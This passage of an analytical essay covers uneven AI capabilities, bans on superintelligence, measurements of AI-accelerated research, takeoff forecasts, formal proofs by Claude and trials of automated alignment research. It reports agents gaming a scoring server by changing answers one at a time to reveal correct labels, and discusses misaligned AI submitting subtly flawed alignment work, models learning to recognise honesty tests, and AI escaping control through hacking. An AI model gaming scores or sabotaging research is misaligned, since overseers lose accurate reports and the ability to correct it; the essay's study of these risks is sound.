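Morris and colleagues propose tracking a model's general abilities as well as its unusually strong ones. They argue that better general abilities make it easier for a model to develop dangerous special ones, so general improvement should serve as an early warning. They also want to know which strong abilities are improving fastest, so that governments can strengthen power grids or banks before AI can attack them.

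The idea is plausible, but Morris and colleagues offer no data for it and call for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real risks. Nearly every AI score has risen, so showing that floors and hacking scores rose together would not be enough to support it. Researchers would need to test many models over several generations on the same easy tasks and the same dangerous ones, then check whether an unusually large rise in a developer's floor tends to come before an unusually large jump in hacking. There would also be little reason to track the floor unless it predicted these jumps better than the model's earlier coding and hacking scores do.

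Researchers could test the cause more directly with two copies of a small model. They would train one copy on its weakest everyday tasks, then give both the same training in hacking inside a sealed environment. If Morris and colleagues are right, the copy whose weakest skills were improved should learn more from the hacking training.

GPT-6 Astra is an awkward case for the proposal because it became very good at hacking while it still failed at counting. Morris and colleagues could reply that counting objects in pictures is irrelevant, and that planning and memory are the parts of the floor that matter. They may be right, but then researchers have to decide which weak abilities belong in the floor before the next strong ability appears. If they choose afterwards, they could make almost any result fit the proposal.

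### A law against superintelligence

The developers' thresholds are company policies, each aimed at a particular ability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much broader law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 but not passed by Congress, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

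If AI stays uneven, the list of precursor traits could matter more than the ban on superintelligence itself. A law that covered only systems better than people at everything would not apply to a model that breaks into company networks but miscounts coffee mugs. Listing precursor traits avoids that gap, but it could also bring in today's products, which may already show some of those traits. Reason magazine makes this criticism in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

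In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, December 2026). Unlike thresholds, a general ban could stop a system whose most dangerous ability nobody had thought to test, and it wouldn't leave the decision to a company that profits from releasing the model. But it would also deny defenders the kind of AI that found the PHP flaws, while people who already had capable open models could keep using them.

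In November, Casar said the next Congress should first consider a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would not depend on whether a system is better than people at everything, but lawmakers would have to set a threshold for how much of the work an AI may do before it counts as building its successor.

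## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

A ban like the one Casar wants would cover an AI that is good at building AI, even if it is bad at other things. A central question about takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, is whether such an uneven system could improve itself quickly. AI is extremely good at programming, which takes up much of an AI researcher's time. It is weaker at choosing which experiments to run, which takes judgment that is hard to check. If people have to keep making those choices, the whole process could stay fairly close to human speed.

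### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The best-known story of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which covers the scenario's later stages, assumes that a company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. It would match the company's best programmer, finish tasks 30 times as fast, and be cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. The forecast then estimates how long the next three steps would take if the company's training compute stayed the same.

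| Milestone | Median date | Speed of software progress (people alone = 1) | Time people alone would need for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

These dates are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the last one runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and the forecasters have since replaced this model.

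Unevenness matters a great deal in the first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to try next. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills are hard for AI. They gave a 30% chance that the step would take new science, such as a way to train a model without an answer key.

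After that, unevenness plays little part in the forecast. In it, a system defined only by its skill at AI research leads in about five months to one that is far better than the best professionals at everything.

Such stories rely on a feedback loop, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes in detail. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Whether this speeds up progress depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. Progress slows if r is less than 1, because the extra researchers can't make up for good ideas running out.

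Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models had been doubling about every six months. That was probably faster than the growth in research effort, which suggests that r is above 1. Forethought saw two main obstacles to the loop: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run, and each new model takes months to train. It thought neither would necessarily stop the loop, because better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for experiments and training. But the argument is about AI that can do every task in AI research, and an uneven system might not be able to do them all.

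### The limit set by the slowest part

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does 26% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.31 times as fast. If AI does that 26% instantly, the speed-up is 1/0.74, or 1.35, and it can go higher only if AI takes on more of the work. If AI does 90% of the work, the limit is 10. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point about the last 5% of a process, which people might have to do because it takes taste or an executive's approval. The limit in that case is 20.

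This would eventually stop Forethought's loop. If AI does 90% of the research ten times as fast as people, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. Doubling AI's speed raises the overall speedup to 6.9 times, and doubling it again raises it to 8.2. Each improvement in AI contributes less to the next one. Under these assumptions, an AI with a persistent weakness in research can't cause a runaway takeoff, though it could still fit ten years of progress into one.

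The formula assumes that f is the share of time the work took before AI, that tasks are done one after another, that researchers do the same mix of tasks as before, and that AI doesn't help with the rest. Real companies break all of these assumptions. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort might test twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Coey expects employers to redesign jobs by splitting them into pieces and giving AI the ones it is good at.

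The economist's version of the formula allows for this. Thomas Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though colleagues there disagree with some of his assumptions. Kwa (2026) uses a standard equation that, in the notation above, becomes

Speed-up = [f·s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is 0, no kind of work can replace another, and the equation becomes the bottleneck formula. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches s^f, which grows without limit as s increases.

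| Share f | AI's speed s | Speed-up if σ = 0 | Speed-up if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 10 | 1.31 | 1.82 |
| 0.26 | unlimited | 1.35 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | unlimited | 10 | unlimited |

With σ at 1, making 26% of the work about 14 times as fast would be enough to double the total.

Kwa had some evidence that the strict version is wrong. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of their time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would only have let them double their other work, by spending all their time on it, and that work would have needed only twice as much code. The eightfold increase means they found uses for far more code than that.

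That is true only if the new code is worth about as much as the old. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people may ask it for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. For this reason, a survey by METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value. Kwa's main equation gives a researcher 2.83 times the output (the square root of eight), which he lowered to about 2.5 to allow for such problems.

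More output per researcher speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the pace of research grows with researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. By that estimate, a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' speed would make research 1.77 times as fast with the same computing power.

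### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic has since published larger figures. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

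Using 90% as f in the bottleneck formula would be a mistake. Code is only part of research, and 90% is a share of the code written now, much of which nobody would have written before. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, AI that did all of it instantly would give a speed-up of 2 under the strict formula, while setting f to 90% would give 10.

The 45-fold increase also probably overstates the gain in productivity. Under Kwa's method, it would mean 6.7 times the output per researcher and research about 2.85 times as fast, even without more computing power. That is near the top of the range that METR later considered plausible, so much of the extra code is probably worth less than the old code.

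Employees' own impressions have similar problems. In March 2026 the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a simple reading of such a claim, that the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now, without tiring. Redwood thought this very unlikely to be true. A commenter on Redwood's blog also objected to measuring the share of work that AI does, because having AI changes what work a company takes on.

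### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

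The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

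The public can't check the most important part of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

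The remaining data fit more than one explanation. The LessWrong user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Epoch AI found steady progress of 14 points a year among public models from all companies since September 2024, without a similar break. However, *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 placed the new Claude Fable 5.2 above that trend. Companies use their best models internally before release, so public models would show any acceleration late.

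METR's finding also covers only tasks with clear answers. Progress on those tasks could double while progress on judgment stayed the same.

### How a doubling can exceed the limit of 1.35

If Claude leads 26% of the research, the bottleneck formula seems to cap the speed-up at 1.35. METR's main figure is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, which is still well over the limit.

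The simplest explanation is that Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. If the 26% took no time and Claude sped up the other 74% by a factor of 1.3, the overall speed-up would be 1.3/0.74, or about 1.76.

Another problem is that 26% is a share of current work, while the formula requires a share of the original work. Suppose a project used to take people 100 days. Claude now does in 14 days what used to take 60, and people still do the other 40 days of work. The project now takes 54 days, which is 1.85 times as fast. Claude's 14 days are only 26% of the new total, although it took over 60% of the original work. Anthropic's ratings may not measure work in days, but the share of current work will usually differ from the share the formula requires.

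Researchers may also have replaced slow work with fast work, as Kwa's equation allows. And METR measured how fast test scores rise, not how fast researchers work. One good idea about training could raise scores sharply without anyone working faster.

There may also be little to explain. If the pace truly rose by a factor of 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.32, just under the 1.35 limit. That limit and METR's doubling are both too uncertain for us to learn much about bottlenecks from the difference between them.

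### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a capability threshold at roughly the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's AI development. In April 2026 the company said it was well short of that. In its public risk report that August, it said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just under two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

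METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones; the policy allows either basis.

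Acting on expectations makes sense because the measurements are so noisy. If the threshold had required proof of a doubling, Anthropic would have been debating whether 1.97 counted as a doubling while its models continued to improve.

Kwa has a different worry about setting the threshold at a doubling of research pace. The threshold counts only the speed-up from AI, but a company's research could also be getting faster because it has more chips. If AI doubled the pace and computing power grew eightfold over two years, Greenblatt's formula would put research at 2 × 8^0.45, or about 5.1 times its original pace, by the time the threshold was reached.

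### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Before a language model learns to answer questions, developers train it to predict text, which is called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

Loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

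*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI companies use this measure to agree on common limits. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

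This looks like AI speeding up research, but the timing has another plausible explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That would produce the same sharp bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the record as showing hardly any pretraining progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

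Pretraining loss doesn't capture all progress in capability, even if pretraining really is accelerating. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their overall capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code. A model that predicts code much better is likely to be a better programmer, but its loss on code doesn't measure whether its weaker abilities have kept up.

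### The case that automated research will bring uneven gains

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon do all AI research, but argues that this still won't quickly produce AI that is good at everything. He reasons that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the material their models would need to practise most jobs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would become excellent at the tests available there and look more generally able than it was.

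Code is unusual because the written record is the work itself. For most jobs, companies have only advice and commentary to train on, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The internet has many strategy tips for the game Dominion, but Reed finds that Claude isn't great at playing it, because learning to write convincing advice is different from learning to win.

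Reed argues that even if automated researchers invent ways to learn from far less data, those methods won't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. The researchers could simulate the missing practice, but they would need to know whether the simulation was accurate. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will choose when a company offers them something new. Even a perfect method for learning on the job would have the same problem, since researchers would need a varied set of real jobs to develop it on.

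This argument is strongest for skills such as negotiating or running a company, and weaker for abilities that an AI can practise on computers, which include some of the most dangerous. An AI could learn to break into networks without any customers, by practising in a simulation much like the ones AISI built. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games also suggests that practice on some tasks carries over to others more than Reed allows. And AI companies already sell their models to a great many businesses and can learn from how customers use them. Reed concludes that superintelligence will still come, but through this slow process of deployment.

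Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a related case in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to *AI 2027*. He argued that AI is good at fast trial and error on narrow goals, such as lowering the loss, but that much research depends on looking through data and following hunches. In one of his projects, a small set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics, which nobody could have found by optimising a score for following instructions. He also doubted that companies would give automated researchers large amounts of scarce computing power.

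Lambert expected a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, and no system so far ahead of people that it would transform a whole field. METR's results count against the first prediction, and the AI proofs of 2026 count against the second, at least in mathematics. He may still be right about messy research, since proofs and well-specified tests are the kind of narrow signal he expected AI to do well on.

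Toner is concerned about the transition. She compares AI progress to mixing hot and cold fluids, where everyone can predict the final temperature but the swirls before that can be violent and last a long time. Automated research might eventually remove most of AI's weaknesses. But if it makes AI better at hacking in 2027 and better at judgment only in 2030, people will have to live for three years with AI that has improved at hacking but not at judgment.

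### Research as the ability that lifts the rest

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept that AI is uneven now, because they expect an AI that is good at research to fix its other weaknesses.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI needn't be very creative to build its own successor. In *Automating AI Research*, he puts the chance that an AI could do so without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. He thinks the field mostly advances when people make a working system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. AI can already do much of that. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

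But the result of that task is easy to measure, and Clark's other evidence is more mixed. In a test where AI agents trained small language models to do well on various benchmarks, the best scored 25 to 28% in spring 2026, while models trained by human teams scored 51%. Clark also said at the time that AI couldn't yet invent radically new ideas. The mathematical results since then make that claim harder to defend, but a new idea in mathematics is much easier to check than one about how to train an AI.

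A reader who commented on Lambert's essay replied more directly that *AI 2027* predicts the higher speeds, such as research going 25 times as fast, only after AI becomes better than people at research as a whole, including the messy parts. It doesn't claim that fast coding alone will be enough. The reader thought even a superhuman coder would make research about three times as fast, not five. To refute the forecast, a critic therefore has to argue that AI will take much longer than a few years of human-speed work to learn the messy parts, not just that research is messy.

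This leaves two gaps. The first is between coding and the rest of AI research, and fast coding helps close it because researchers can try more ways of training judgment. The second is between AI research and everything else people do. Reed's argument applies to the second. An AI could close the first gap in 2027 and still be bad at running a company for years. The second gap protects people from an AI takeover only if the takeover would require an ability the AI still lacks.

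### What to expect in 2027

Mowshowitz thinks that METR's findings put AI several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that on a simple extrapolation AI would be fully improving itself in less than a year. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of pretraining breakthroughs as early as 2027. Clark's forecast extends to the end of 2028.

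These extrapolations depend heavily on the last part of the work. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures, under 1% in February and 26% in August, passes 50% early in 2027 and reaches 100% early in 2028. But the bottleneck formula limits the speed-up to 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so most of the speed-up comes at the end. If the remaining tasks are the hardest to check, growth will probably slow before then.

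If Reed is right, models will get much better at code, mathematics and AI research in 2027, while other work will improve mainly where companies have deployed AI and collected data. If Lambert is right, people and AI will go on doing research together, with computing power limiting the pace. A researcher could test which side is right by picking a set of jobs that no developer trains on, keeping the results secret, and checking whether new models improve at them soon after AI research speeds up. Rising scores on programming tests would not settle the question, because both sides expect them.

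### Amodei's proposed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Amodei had called in June for binding rules like those for aircraft, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

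The wait would matter most in a fast takeoff. If AI cut the time to build a new generation to one month, a 75-day wait before starting on the next would make each cycle three and a half times as long. A company could go through no more than four to six such generations a year, however good AI became at research. In the *AI 2027* forecast, one wait after each of the first three milestones would delay superintelligence from April 2028 to between October 2028 and January 2029.

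That delay is short for something so important, but small faults would also build up less over fewer generations. Clark gives the example of a safety method that is 99.9% accurate each time an AI builds its successor. Its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. A company would reach the fiftieth generation in about four years at one generation a month, or in ten years at five a year.

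If AI stays unable to do part of the research, the wait would delay research less. A new generation might still take six months, and researchers could use the older model to prepare the next one during the wait. If Reed is right that progress depends on real-world practice, a company could use those months to sell the new model and learn from its customers, unless the law also delayed its release. The wait would then hardly slow progress, but it would give testers time to find out what the new model was unusually good or bad at.

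In either case the law would need to define "much stronger", which is difficult when AI is uneven. Loss would be a poor measure by itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could make a model far more capable without crossing a limit based on it. An average over many tests could also miss a model that had improved only at AI research, which is the improvement the wait is meant to catch. A direct test of how much a model speeds up research would be a better measure, but METR had 11 weeks of unusual access to Anthropic and still couldn't say with confidence whether the speedup was closer to 1.3x or 3x.

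## Software proofs and alignment research done by AI

Amodei's proposed wait would give safety researchers a few months with each new generation of AI, and they could do far more in that time if AI did much of the work. Many researchers hope AI will become good enough at alignment research to make its successors safe before any AI can take over.

The hope of using AI for alignment research depends on which abilities arrive first. Suppose AI reaches the level of the best alignment researchers in 2028 and becomes able to take over in 2031. People would then have three years to use it for this research before it could take over, but they would have no such period if the dates were reversed.

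### The window between useful and dangerous

One reader of the "buggy mess" essay pointed out that AI too flawed to take over is not a lasting solution, because people still need something that stops any AI from killing them, or a cheap method of alignment. Another thought flawed AI could help find that method. A misaligned AI that was superhuman at alignment research, but too weak elsewhere to take over, might do good research just to hide its real aims, and people could use the results to make later systems safe. This reader doubted that an AI could be that good at alignment research and still be unable to take over, but gave it at least a 10% chance.

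A misaligned AI would have a reason to do good work only where people can tell good work from bad. Elsewhere it could hand in subtly flawed work without being detected. An AI with no hidden aims wouldn't do this on purpose, but people would still need to spot its mistakes.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He concludes that somebody will probably have AI capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts for at least some time before people lose control. He expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of such research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself.

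This works less well for very uneven AI. If hacking skill were enough for an AI to escape, a successor to GPT-6 Astra might do so while still poor at research that takes judgment. It might need to solve alignment later, but people would already have lost control by then.

People also need time to learn which of the AI's results they can trust. If AI becomes an expert researcher two years before it becomes dangerous, and people need 18 months to learn where it is reliable, they have six months left. This learning takes little time when a machine can check the work.

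### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this work as a response to AI that can easily find and exploit bugs.

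The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes code, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Small test programs, called entry points, feed the inputs to each library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these entry points exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and in some cases it had to patch the code before it could prove anything.

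The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second for a year would test only about 30 trillion of them, so fuzzing can find crashes but can't prove that there are none.

A proof covers all inputs by reasoning about the program's steps. Suppose a loop copies bytes into a space with room for 100. The prover looks for a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass, such as "the position is between 0 and 100". If the program also stops copying at 100, it can never write outside the space, whatever the bytes are. A real proof combines many such statements, and a small program checks every step.

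As in mathematics, failed attempts use up only computing time. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If people have chosen the right statement and the checker accepts the proof, they can rely on it even if they distrust the AI that wrote it.

The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. It has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines. That is 900 times as many as seL4 has, and about 750,000 for each entry point. No person could read all of Claude's proofs, but checking them doesn't require that.

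The seL4 proof establishes much more, however, because it shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Claude's proofs show only that the test programs don't crash, so an image library could pass even if it turned every photograph into a black square.

Claude's proofs also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V chips. Because the proofs are about the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but they don't cover the same library compiled for x86 chips, which are far more common and harder to model. Eight days later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 announced a machine-checked proof that covers a complete run of an x86 program on Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first such proof published.

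### What the person who writes the specification has to get right

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from given definitions and assumptions. It doesn't check whether the definitions match the real program or whether the proved property is the one people want, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that does this kind of verification, so they have an interest in making this point, but their examples are convincing.

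One research team asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude largely reproduced the one in the appendix of the paper that introduced the method Etcd uses. This description passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's own code. Descriptions by leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

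The formal statement of a theorem can also be wrong. Researchers gave one AI system a deliberately false step to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system declared x to be a whole number without flagging the assumption. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

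"This program never crashes" is relatively easy to specify, because it is short and means nearly the same thing for every program. More ambitious specifications require more decisions. To specify a queue that several programs share, somebody has to decide whether order matters, whether memory can run out and which operations might be interrupted. The seL4 team spent years on such work. If specification had taken five of the project's 20 person-years (the five is invented for illustration), even instant proofs would have made the project only four times as fast. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) expects engineers to build systems around the parts that machines can verify, but warns that formally verified systems still have bugs.

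Even with these limits, such proofs could lengthen the window by delaying its end. Code without memory errors leaves fewer ways for an escaping AI, or a criminal using AI, to break into other people's computers, so a takeover would require more ability.

### How wrong alignment research could pass

Nobody knows how to write the corresponding theorem for alignment. Researchers have not agreed on how to translate "This model will never deceive its users" into a statement about the numbers inside the model. Developers can't test the claim directly either, because they would have to give a possibly hostile AI a real opportunity to do serious harm.

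Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests, and then judge what these imply about how the model behaves in the world. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that humans make systematic errors when judging it. The paper's argument doesn't depend on AI sabotaging the research.

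Suppose a company asks its AI to make the next model more honest. The AI tries a hundred training methods and reports the one that most reduces lying on a standard test. But the model trained with that method has only learned to recognise the test, and it still lies elsewhere. Every number in the report is correct, a human reviewer sees a large and repeatable improvement, and a second AI confirms it with the same test, so the company releases the model.

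People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes made by AI will be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI will also make some kinds of errors that reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what it is being tested for.

Copies of one model also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that all three fail together because they depend on the same false assumption, the figure rises to about 5.1%. Adding more tests that depend on that assumption can't bring it below 5%.

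In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether, a medium thought to carry light, after experiments failed to support it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to find mistakes later, because people might discover them only after releasing a misaligned AI. This risk is most serious near the end of the window, because people can survive many earlier mistakes and learn from them.

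### Two trials of automated alignment research

Anthropic's research programme ran two trials in 2026 in which AI did alignment research, both on problems with a score. In the April trial, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers to learn from. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the performance gap recovered:

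PGR = (trained model − weak teacher) / (ideal model − weak teacher)

The ideal model is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ideal model 80%, a PGR of 0.5 means the trained model reaches 70%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents had more working hours and were free to invent new methods, so the comparison wasn't equal, but the difference is still very large.

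The team took two methods for judging chat replies and tried them on mathematics and coding. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. When the team tried a leading method with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could send answers to a scoring server as often as they liked, so for the five questions they were least sure of, they changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose. That revealed the correct answers. When the team blocked some tricks, the agents found others.

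The August trial was larger and had better safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a way to retrain a small open model so that it scored higher on three to five public tests. Each attempt allowed about half an hour of training. The researchers withheld another test from the agents.

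The leading method improved the hidden-test score for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always worked in open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers had worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

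But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts per problem, which inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

The trial also contains a small example of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. To be accepted, a method had to leave the model's general abilities intact. Yet instruction following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check used samples so small that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report this, but a reader who saw only that every method had passed would wrongly conclude that general abilities were intact.

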